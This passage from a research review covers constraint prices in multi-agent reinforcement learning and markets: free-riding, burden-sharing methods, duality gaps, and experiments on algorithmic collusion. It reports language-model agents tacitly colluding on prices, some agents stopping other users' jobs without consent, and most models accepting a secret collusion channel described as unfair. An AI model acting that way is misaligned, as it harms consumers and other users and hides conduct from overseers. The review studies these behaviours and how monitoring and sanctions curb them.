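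The auction may explain why, because a builder who pays for an empty block could lose the next auction, and a rival would then benefit from the lower fee. Producers who build their own blocks don't face this risk, and *Galaxy Era* (2025) notes that they could already run such strategies. Stichler's data leave out the roughly 10% of blocks that didn't go through the auction, and any private deals between producers and builders. He also didn't test for fee manipulation itself. A direct test would compare how often a producer publishes an empty block just before another block of its own with how often it does so at other times.

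The risk to builders depends on the auction's design. *Galaxy Era* simulates execution tickets, a proposal to sell block-production rights in advance, which could give buyers more notice of their slots. Stichler warns that some proposed designs would remove builders' risk of losing the next block to a rival. The Ethereum Foundation's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, will write the separation between producers and builders into the protocol, but as of early December 2026 it was running only on test networks.

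Theory does not yet fully account for these changes. Gafni and Yaish described the study of fee rules over many blocks as not yet well consolidated, and a year later Ganesh and colleagues still analyzed only a single block. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, from October 2026, treats multi-block strategies as something producers do not yet exploit at scale.

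## Free-riding under a shared penalty in multi-agent reinforcement learning

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the constraint price is usually a training signal that affects only what the agents learn to do, whereas Ethereum's base fee is a real charge. A designer limits the team's total cost, such as the number of collisions per episode (one complete run of the task). The training program subtracts λ times the team's cost from every agent's reward, lets the agents learn for a while, measures the new cost and adjusts λ by the usual update rule.

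Every agent gets the same penalty, whoever caused the cost, so agents with separate rewards have a reason to free-ride.

### An agent that refuses to cut

Suppose two agents, C and D, each use 3 units of a resource and their shared limit is 4, so together they must cut 2 units. Cutting y units reduces an agent's reward by y²/2, so each further unit reduces it by about y. Each agent's penalty is λ times the team's excess, λ(2 − y_C − y_D).

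A gradient learner that treats the price λ as given increases its cut y until the reward lost by cutting the next unit equals the penalty removed, which happens at y = λ. The price settles at 1, where each agent cuts 1 unit and loses 0.5.

Suppose C refuses to cut anything. D still cuts λ units, so the excess disappears only when λ reaches 2. D then makes the whole cut, and the total cost of meeting the limit doubles from 1 to 2. D bears all of this cost, while C loses nothing because the penalty is zero once the team meets its limit. If D also refused, the excess would stay at 2 and λ would rise without end, so the agent that can commit to refusing first has the advantage.

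Refusing to cut does leave C worse off while λ climbs, because C shares the penalty on the remaining excess. If η is 0.02 and C stops cutting when λ is 1, C breaks even after about 138 rounds without discounting. A less patient agent only partly refuses to cut. C's best constant cut is 0.88 units at γ = 0.9 and 0.47 units at γ = 0.99, and it falls to zero as γ approaches 1.

The incentive reverses if the penalty is λ times each agent's own remaining use. C then loses 2.5 if both agents cut 1 unit (2 in penalty and 0.5 from cutting). If C refuses to cut, λ rises to 2 and applies to all 3 of its units, so it loses 6. A farsighted C would cut more than its share, as A did when it held back to lower the price per unit. Its best cut is 5/3 units, which lowers λ to 1/3 and leaves C with a total loss of 1.83.

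Some methods multiply λ by the team's whole cost instead of the excess. Price-taking agents behave the same way in all three cases. A farsighted agent does not:

| λ multiplies | C's loss if both cut 1 | C's loss if it refuses | C's best long-run cut | C's loss at that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's excess | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C's own remaining use | 2.5 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| The team's whole remaining use | 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

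In the last row, C does best by making the entire cut itself, because that drives λ to zero and removes a penalty on 4 units. The payment arrangement therefore determines whether manipulation leads an agent to cut too little or too much.

The last two rows apply only if C counts the penalty as a real loss. An owner who judges a trained agent only by its original reward would ignore the penalty and prefer refusal under all three arrangements. C's owner can also make C cut less without programming a refusal, by multiplying C's reward by 10 before training. An ordinary gradient learner then cuts only λ/10, so the price settles at 1.82, with C cutting 0.18 units and D cutting 1.82.

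### One limit, many divisions

If the limit of 4 units is hard and there is no common price, every way of dividing the 2 units of cuts is an equilibrium, just as A and B could split their 10 units in many ways. Each division is a generalised Nash equilibrium. Unlike in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the other agents' behaviour also determines which choices an agent is allowed to make.

The mathematician J. B. Rosen showed in 1965 how to narrow these down. A normalised equilibrium is one in which the agents' individual multipliers, which measure what the limit costs each of them at the margin, stand in a ratio fixed in advance. In the example, each agent's multiplier equals its own cut:

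| Ratio of C's multiplier to D's | C's cut | D's cut | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 : 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.64 |
| 0 : 1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

A common λ selects the first row, and C's refusal moves the outcome to the last.

A training method can also reach the last row when no agent is trying to exploit another. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that works without a price. The agents start with policies that meet the limit. In each iteration, every agent works out its best policy within the limit while the others stay fixed, and the agent with the most to gain switches. The algorithm provably ends at a Nash equilibrium in games where a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its policy. For C and D, that function is the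 total cost of cutting. If each starts by cutting all 3 of its units, they have the same amount to gain, so suppose C switches first. It can stop cutting because D's cuts already satisfy the limit. D can then reduce its cut only to 2, and the algorithm stops there.

### Choosing who bears the burden

Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, propose that the training program should learn the division. Their method, Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation (LiRA), gives agent i a responsibility share ρ_i. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. With N agents, agent i's reward falls by

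N · λ · ρ_i × the team's cost

Equal shares of 1/N reproduce the usual penalty, and the price λ still follows the team's total cost. For agents C and D, λ settles at 1 whatever the shares are, and C cuts 2ρ_C units.

Cao and colleagues prove that there is exactly one normalised equilibrium for each set of positive shares. As the shares change, the equilibrium moves smoothly and every binding constraint stays at its limit, but welfare can rise or fall. The theorem requires that each agent's payoff is concave in its own action, the shared costs are convex, the same constraints bind throughout, and the agents' incentives satisfy strong monotonicity, a condition that rules out multiple equilibria.

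Equal shares are best for C and D, because under a common price both lose the same amount of reward from the last unit they cut. Unequal shares can help when agents affect each other's rewards. In an example that Cao and colleagues solve exactly, two agents each want 1 unit of each of two resources, and total use of each resource is limited to 1 unit. Agent 1 gains 1/4 for every unit of the first resource that agent 2 uses and loses 1/4 for every unit of the second. The signs are reversed for agent 2. With equal shares, each agent takes half of each resource and welfare is −1/2. If agent 1 instead bears three quarters of the responsibility for the first resource and one quarter for the second, welfare rises to −3/8 and use of both resources stays at the limit.

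In practice the shares have to change while the agents are still learning. LiRA does this in cycles:

1. It makes several copies of the current agents and trains each copy for a few updates under the current shares.
2. It measures the copies' welfare by their original rewards, without the penalty.
3. From these results it estimates how a small change in each share would affect welfare. The estimate counts both the direct effect on the agents' updates and the effect of the different experience that the changed agents collect.
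4. It adjusts the shares, discards the copies and trains the real agents for a number of updates.

Cao and colleagues tested LiRA on four simulated tasks. In CityLearn, three buildings try to keep comfortable temperatures under a cap on the district's electricity use. In MABIM, 400 agents each manage the stock of one product, with limits on rejected orders at two links between warehouses and stores. Seven agents collect a common resource in Harvest, and four agents drive cars in MetaDrive. One alternative to LiRA gave all agents equal shares, and the other learned a separate multiplier for each agent. The figures are averages over three training runs, or six for MetaDrive:

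| Task | Measure | Limit | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityLearn | Comfort reward (thousands) | – | −16.87 | −16.87 | −14.51 |
| | Electricity above the cap (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 | 28.44 | 28.73 |
| MABIM | Welfare (millions) | – | −596.31 | −597.27 | −591.36 |
| | Rejections, first link (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 | 21.56 | 21.30 |
| | Rejections, second link (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 | 27.54 | 28.68 |
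| Harvest | Welfare | – | 42.73 | 44.73 | 50.27 |
| | Shared cost | 68 | 33.24 | 33.38 | 36.82 |
| MetaDrive | Welfare | – | 49.72 | 60.94 | 64.26 |
| | Safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 | 1.337 | 0.890 |

LiRA has the highest average welfare in every task, up to 29% above equal shares. But in every task its gain over equal shares is smaller than the standard deviation between the equal-share runs, and there were few runs. All three methods exceeded the first limit in MABIM. In Harvest the teams used only about half of their allowance. When usage is that low, the update rule pushes λ towards zero and the shares stop mattering, so LiRA's gain in Harvest is weak evidence of how well it divides a burden.

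The separate multipliers did exactly as well as equal shares in CityLearn because they started out equal, were all updated from the same district-wide cost, and therefore stayed equal.

LiRA was also sensitive to its settings. Cao and colleagues tried six alternatives in CityLearn, changing one setting at a time. All six exceeded the electricity limit on average, and three gave less comfort than equal shares. For instance, looking four updates ahead instead of two lowered the comfort reward from −14.51 thousand to −19.03 thousand.

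One CityLearn run shows where the improvement came from. Under equal shares, Buildings 1 and 2 were too cold for much of the time and Building 3 was often too warm. LiRA gave the first two shares of 0.395 and 0.387, and Building 3 only 0.218. All three cooled less:

| | Change in electricity use (kWh) | Change in comfort reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | −37.6 | +4,430 |
| Building 2 | −32.7 | +480 |
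| Building 3 | −18.9 | −30 |

The overcooled buildings lost nothing by using less electricity. A fully trained agent would have stopped overcooling to improve its own comfort, even without a penalty. In this run, LiRA mostly corrected poor learning, and there was little real sacrifice to allocate among the agents.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that deep neural networks violate the theorem's conditions and that their method doesn't guarantee an improvement with these networks. The shares also stay the same in every situation, so a building can't bear more responsibility at peak hours than at night.

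LiRA also assumes that a planner chooses the shares and the agents accept them. It does not protect against C's owner, who multiplied C's reward by 10. A planner that maximises the sum of the reported rewards would want C to cut 0.18 units and D to cut 1.82. Equal shares already produce these cuts, so the planner would have no reason to change the shares. Agents that anticipate the planner's response also have a reason to exaggerate how much reward they lose by cutting, as in the ratchet effect that Weitzman analysed.

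Separate limits would stop C from passing its burden to D. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025) studies devices that can send computing tasks to a shared server. Each device has its own multiplier and its own cap on how often it may use the server. If C and D each had a cap of 2 units, C's refusal would raise only C's multiplier. But the system occasionally adjusts the caps using each device's estimate of its own performance under different caps, so an owner who wanted a larger cap could try to distort their device's estimate.

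### Blaming the wrong agent

A team can also divide a burden badly when no agent has anything to gain from free-riding. Agents have no such incentive in the tasks that Zheng and colleagues study, because they all share one reward. The difficulty there is credit assignment, or working out whose actions caused a result.

One of their tasks has three robots pushing a package around an obstacle. To avoid a collision, one robot may need to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. An equal penalty discourages all three from what they were doing, and the team can get stuck. The proposed remedy, SafeDiSTL, uses a model of the robots' physics to calculate how strongly each robot's action affected the violation, and divides the penalty in proportion. The multiplier still follows the team's total cost. With one obstacle, the results were as follows:

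| Training method | Reached the goal | Avoided the obstacle | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Undivided penalty | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

With the undivided penalty, the robots did both less often than robots that ignored the obstacle. In a traffic task, SafeDiSTL kept 71% of the throughput of unconstrained agents, while two standard constrained methods kept 48% and 42% with similar levels of congestion. SafeDiSTL helped much less with three obstacles, where only 3.5% of its attempts succeeded safely. SafeDiSTL counts only new peaks in the violation, whereas the standard methods count it at every step, so the better division of the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

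Better credit assignment wouldn't stop C from refusing. A unit cut by C reduces the excess as much as a unit cut by D, so SafeDiSTL would give them equal penalties, as before. This suggests a way to distinguish free-riding from poor credit assignment. If contributing its share would lower an agent's original reward, the agent has a motive to free-ride that more accurate feedback won't remove. If its reward would stay the same or rise, as it did for the overcooled buildings, the agent has more likely failed to learn what its actions do.

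### Agents that work for different users

Agents with different owners have the clearest motive to free-ride. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single language-model agent that served every user with groups of agents that each served one user, across 77 scenarios in four settings. None of the scenarios had a constraint price λ, so the experiments show how such agents share a limit but not whether they would manipulate the price.

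In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens that was too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four users wanted 288 million tokens and had 100 million. Each user's agent could start, stop and resize jobs. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible value:

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all users | 64% | 32% |
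| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Many agents did nothing. In teams of four that could exchange messages, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. For GPT-5.6-sol, the proportion dropped from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. This was the closest the agents came to shifting the burden of the constraint onto others, but episodes with such interference usually had higher group scores than other episodes of the same scenario. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the users' agents had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgments against those of people.

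The other settings also produced worse group outcomes, often for reasons unrelated to selfishness:

- In a software project, four agents competed for time to test and merge their code before a deadline. Teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value, compared with more than 90% for a single agent, because they rarely handled the most valuable changes first.
- In a fully booked clinic, patients' agents often failed to book urgent appointments. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases. Three added instructions, including a rule to book a same-day visit, raised this to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.
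- In group orders and bookings, one user's request had almost always reached the agent that completed the order, but that agent had the message in view in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes with a check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73% then honoured the request. Without the check, 46% did.

In the token-budget setting, adding an agent to direct the others also improved the Claude teams at every team size. Poor coordination probably caused most of the damage, since instructions and better procedures repaired so much of it. An agent that gained from leaving the work to others would have a reason to resist such repairs.

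A common price might not help such agents coordinate, because identical agents may all react to it in the same way. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to spread out their requests to complete eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. When all nine agents saw the same arbitrary number, they completed 5.12, and when each saw a different number, they completed 7.25. The total number of requests for each option was nearly the same in the last two cases, but the requests were better spread within each group when the agents saw different numbers.

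More capable agents don't necessarily solve this problem. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) simulated agents that chose whether to use a resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. Whether greater sophistication reduced overload depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents.

### When no price works for a willing team

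Sometimes no value of λ leads a team to the best policy within its limit, even if every agent wants to cooperate. Suppose two robots can deliver a package worth 2, but only if both go. Each robot that goes uses 1 unit of energy, and the team may use 1 unit per round on average. If the robots choose independently, with probabilities p and q of going, the Lagrangian is

L = 2pq − λ(p + q − 1)

Within the limit, they do best when each goes half the time. They then both go in a quarter of the rounds, for an average reward of 0.5. But no price leads them to this policy. Below λ = 1, L is highest when both always go, which uses twice the allowed energy. Above λ = 1, it is highest when both always stay. At λ = 1, always going and always staying both give L = 1, while going half the time gives only 0.5.

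The difference between 1 and 0.5 is the duality gap. In general, the gap is the smallest maximum of L over all prices, minus the best reward the team can earn within its limits. Here the gap arises because the robots can't coordinate their random choices. If both saw the same coin toss and went only on heads, they would earn 1 on average within the energy limit, and the gap would vanish.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that a single learner has no duality gap for a broad class of policies. In *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) show that this result fails for teams whose members act independently. In one of their examples the gap is 3/4, and the primal-dual method breaks the limits in every round of training. Their alternative, which has no multiplier, improves the reward while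 the constraints hold and switches to restoring a constraint when one fails. It finds the best policy in that example, but in another it never meets the limit, while the primal-dual method does so in one step. Alatur and colleagues prove that a gap can also occur when agents have different rewards, and warn that the primal-dual method may then return unsafe policies.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that there is no gap if the set of available team policies is convex, meaning that the team can also use mixtures of its policies, as it can with the coin toss. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that choose independently and assume that the gap is zero whenever some policy meets the limit with room to spare. The two robots are a counterexample, because they have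 a gap even though staying at home uses no energy.

Even at the right price, a policy that maximises the Lagrangian may be the wrong one. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents have to visit several areas often enough. At the optimal multipliers, two areas can offer the same reward, so a team that visits only one of them maximises the Lagrangian just as well as a team that visits both.

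The price can also fail because training doesn't bring it to a useful level. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained teams to fight simulated battles with a limit on casualties. When the price was five times the level that weighted cost and reward equally, the agents avoided combat and won no battles. In a robot task with a tight speed limit, the learned price rose too slowly to enforce the limit. With a step size ten times larger, the robot kept to the limit but earned less reward.

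Performance also depends on how often the price changes. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (Jeong, Ko and Hong, 2026) compared two methods for mobile networks with budgets for energy and for switching users between base stations. One method changed its prices after each episode, and the other in every time slot. The second nearly reached its final performance after one training episode. Under tight budgets, however, its prices took time to build up, so it began to ration too late. Rescaling those prices removed much of the resulting performance gap.

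## Collusion between learning algorithms: the experimental evidence

If A and B pay for their own use, they can collude by pushing the price from its right level of 1 down to zero and then taking their efficient 6 and 4 units for free. Total use then equals capacity, so the price stays at zero.

At η = 0.02, pushing the price down takes the 50 units of unused capacity calculated earlier, or ten rounds if both agents halve their use. They are worse off in each of the first four rounds, but by the ninth the falling price has repaid them both. After that, they earn the following in every round:

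| | Right price | Zero price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 0 |
| Units for A and B | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| A's payoff after paying | 4.75 | 10.75 |
| B's payoff after paying | 1.55 | 5.55 |
| Operator's revenue | 10 | 0 |
| Total utility | 16.30 | 16.30 |

The agents stay within the limit and total utility is at its maximum, but the price no longer carries any information. Suppose A's needs drop and its utility changes from 6 ln x to 4 ln x. The efficient division is now 5 units each at a price of 0.8. With the price stuck at zero, A has no reason to give up its sixth unit, and total utility stays 0.16 below the new maximum.

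Each agent can also make a short-term gain by cheating. If A takes 8 units for one round, it gains 1.73, while the price rises only to 0.04. If both agents then return to 6 and 4, the price stays at 0.04 and A pays 0.24 per round, so the charges take eight rounds to cancel its gain. Discounted at γ = 0.9, these later charges total 2.16, so A loses overall by cheating. B still profits, because it gains 1.62 from taking two extra units and its later charges total only 1.44. With η = 0.002, the charges would be a tenth as large, and both agents would profit from cheating.

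The update rule is therefore a weak deterrent, and a lasting arrangement usually requires the agents to punish each other. B could respond to A's extra units by returning to its price-taking demand, which is 100 units at a price of 0.04. If A stayed at 6 units, the next price would be 1.96. The main question in research on algorithmic collusion is whether learners discover threats like this. Nearly all of that research concerns sellers, who hold back output to keep a price up, whereas A and B hold back their use to bring a price down.

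### Q-learning sellers

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) is the standard demonstration. Two Q-learning programs sold similar but not identical products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. Every round, each program chose one of 15 prices, remembering only the two prices from the round before. The discount factor was 0.95. The programs experimented at random, less and less often, until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds.

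In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by where profits fell between these two cases:

profit gain = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The average profit gain was 85% over 1,000 sessions and between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning settings. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

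To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other retaliated in the next round. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program lowered its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When future profits were heavily discounted (γ = 0.35), the profit gain was only 16%, and programs without memory also earned little more than the Nash profit. One would expect both results if the threat of retaliation were keeping prices up.

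High prices alone would not have shown collusion. Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had found earlier that Q-learning sellers who choose quantities produce less than in the Nash equilibrium. The sellers produced even less when they were myopic and had no memory, which made threats impossible. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had simply failed to learn the best strategy.

Critics have raised the same objection to Q-learning experiments in general. According to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), some researchers attribute the high prices to too little exploration and others to the learning rule itself. John Asker and colleagues found that prices depend on whether an algorithm also learns from what its other options would have earned. An operator loses revenue whether its users are colluding or learning badly, but better algorithms would solve the problem only in the second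 case.

Many other algorithms learn to compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learners, not including Q-learning, in a market where the cheaper seller wins every customer. One of the seven was UCB, which favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain. After 10 million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB were near the competitive price, compared with 5 of the 7 with it. Two UCB learners paired with each other kept the price close to the maximum.

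A no-regret learner would have difficulty keeping to the zero-price arrangement, because minimizing ordinary regret leads it to take more when the price is low, as when A holds back alone.

Q-learners also learn slowly. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle, which is about 19 months if a price changes every minute, though profits began to rise much earlier. The programs' strategies also depended on their opponents. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain dropped to about 20%, but the programs recovered most of this loss in less than a tenth of the original time.

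### Language models that set prices

Language models need no such training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent received the prices from the last 100 rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program, and the two could not communicate.

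Fish and colleagues instructed all agents to maximise long-run profit and ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each. The profitability prompt included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and the undercutting prompt included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the Nash level under both. They averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds with the undercutting prompt. With the profitability prompt, prices were higher and total profits came close to the monopoly level. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 agents given the profitability prompt set prices averaging about 1.79.

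The agents' written plans suggest a possible cause. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence, such as a warning against drastic price cuts. Sentences like this raised the next price by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences in favour of undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount.

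The evidence that these agents punish each other is weaker than for Q-learners. With the profitability prompt, when one seller's price was 0.10 lower, the other's price in the next round was only 0.01 lower. With the undercutting prompt, it was about 0.002 lower. The agents may keep prices high to avoid a price war even when the actual retaliation is mild.

Fish and colleagues also had agents with the two prompts compete against each other. Both agents still charged more than the Nash price, but the one with the undercutting prompt charged less than its rival and earned more, benefiting from the rival's higher price.

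The result depends on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and again found higher prices with the profitability prompt. But prices exceeded the monopoly price in only about 5% of those runs, and with the undercutting prompt the average price was below the Nash level.

### Mixing models, patience and information

Firms that share a market may use different software and have different goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied these conditions one at a time, mostly with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They set an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profits:

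| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner that was still learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learner with a fixed strategy | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
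| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the agents weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Three agents reached higher prices than two but took longer to settle.

The effect of patience is less clear than the table suggests. Fish and colleagues added a sentence to their undercutting prompt saying that earlier profits are always preferable to later ones. The average price was almost unchanged, at 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. So an operator can't rely on such a sentence to give a language model a low discount factor.

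Lee tested whether mixing models from different companies prevents collusion. He placed four small models, with their reasoning set to the minimum, in markets with four sellers and ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. Sellers had a considerable incentive to cheat, because undercutting three rivals charging the monopoly price could raise a seller's profit for the round from 0.20 to 0.34.

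When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek's model. GPT-5 nano had no profit gain, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. These results suggest that the weak collusion Keppo and colleagues found among four DeepSeek agents may not hold for other models.

Mixing different models in a market did not reduce collusion on average. Adding Gemini made markets more collusive than the single-model markets of the same sellers, while adding Claude made them less so. Among the mixed markets, only the one with all four models had significantly less collusion than the average single-model market.

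Gemini started with the highest prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in mixed markets. The others charged a few cents less and took its customers, and after prices settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. Similarly, in the earlier example of one-sided manipulation, A made the sacrifice, but B gained more from the lower price.

Prices also depend on how a company connects a model to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could keep prices high if they saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and named a new price every round, even when the cheaper seller won every customer. Other agents received only summaries of their own profits and chose a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds. When these agents played each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. In some mixed markets, one agent set a high price and the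 other learned to stay just below it. The first then cut its price from time to time to win customers back.

An operator that sets a constraint price controls some of this information. If it publishes each agent's use, the agents can see who is cheating. If it publishes only λ, they can work out total use but not each other's use, unless there are only two of them.

### Choosing quantities at a common price

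In the experiments so far, each seller set its own price. In Cournot markets, sellers choose quantities, and their total output determines one price for everyone, just as total use of a shared constraint determines its price. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) had language models choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The agents saw their own past decisions, total output, prices and profits, but not the formula that linked them.

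The models produced less than the Nash equilibrium quantity, which kept prices, and usually profits, above their equilibrium levels. Deshpande and Jacobson give the highest price both as 200% of the Nash price and as 200% above it, so it was at least double. They argue that the models were not simply bad at the task, because they made nearly optimal choices against opponents that always played the Nash strategy or a best response. The models also invested close to the optimal amount while producing far less than the Nash quantity. In markets with firms of different sizes, the large and medium-sized firms restricted output, while small firms produced about their Nash quantity or more.

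Forcing only the few largest firms to play a best response brought prices back to the Nash level. A similar rule would end the zero-price arrangement, because if A always chose what was best for the current round, it would take 6/λ units and the price could not stay near zero. But to enforce the rule, the operator would have to control A's software or know its utility function.

Firms that sell several products can also collude by dividing the products between them. In an experiment by Ryan Lin and colleagues, two firms run by language models each withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. Users of two network links could divide the links in the same way, so that each link had one main user and a low price. This form of collusion requires more than one shared resource.

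In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such market division. They compared three regimes across six pairings of language models, with 90 runs per regime. The first had no rules against collusion, and the second added a written ban to the prompts. The third had a public rulebook that listed sanctions and ways for a firm to return to good standing. A monitoring program looked for evidence of collusion in public market results, and a controller applied the listed sanctions.

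The sanctions reduced the average collusion score from 3.1 to 1.8 and the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%. The written ban brought no reliable improvement. The monitor could recognise collusion because firms that divide a market leave a visible pattern of specialisation. A and B leave no such pattern at 6 and 4 units, because those are also the efficient amounts.

Garra compared other deterrents in the price-setting market. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the Nash level. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding an active extra seller had the largest effect and pushed prices below the Nash level for the enlarged market.

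Damages would be difficult to apply to a constraint price because the operator would need to know the right price to calculate them, and it was using the update rule to find that price. A new user can push the price up without the operator knowing the right one. If a new user arrives while A and B are getting 6 and 4 units for free, and takes 1 unit per round, the price rises by 0.02 every round until someone cuts back.

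In most of these experiments the agents had no private way to communicate, but agents that share a computing budget may be able to exchange messages. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered twelve models a secret channel or secret strategic advice and told them it was unfair to the other players. Ten accepted at least 98% of the time. The two that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted the same tools when the offer used neutral wording. Neither of the two test games had a constraint price, though one involved a shared resource that the players had to maintain.

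### Petrol stations and airport drivers

Field evidence is much harder to interpret, because researchers can't see the software or rerun the market. The best-known case is the German petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

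An earlier working paper from Assad's project reports that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one station adopted, but rose by 28% if both did. A Marketing Science Institute talk summary (MSI, 2024) reports a 30% increase in markets with two or three stations if all of them adopted.

One would expect this pattern if the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other. It doesn't prove that they punish price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did. Faster reactions may be enough to produce the pattern. Lee cites work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which faster pricing technology at some firms raised all sellers' prices.

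Surge pricing at ride-hailing companies is closer to a shared constraint price. Fares rise when an algorithm finds too few drivers for the number of passengers, and every driver in the area benefits. Drivers can exploit this by staying logged off to create a shortage. The security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to this weakness in *Uber Drivers Hacking the System to Cause Surge Pricing* (2017), which quotes a driver's message to others on an online forum: "Guys, stay logged off until surge."

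Two years later, WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* described drivers doing this at Reagan National Airport, outside Washington. It reported that 120 to 150 drivers would gather in one car park. Several times a night they switched off their apps together for a minute or two, then switched them back on and collected the higher fare. One driver said they started five minutes before a plane landed. ABC7 News reported that the surge added $10, $12 or sometimes $19.

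*Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019) reports that Lyft said it would deactivate drivers who tampered with prices. Uber told Gizmodo that the practice was neither widespread nor allowed and that the company had technical safeguards. The accounts rest on what drivers said and include no fare records showing how often the method worked.

These drivers were people who could talk to each other, so their behavior is not evidence of tacit collusion between algorithms. It does show that a price that reacts quickly can be manipulated with little sacrifice. Each driver was unavailable for only a minute or two just before demand arrived. By contrast, A and B would have to leave a total of five rounds' capacity unused to bring their price to zero, or fifty rounds' capacity at η = 0.002.

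### From sellers' prices to a constraint price

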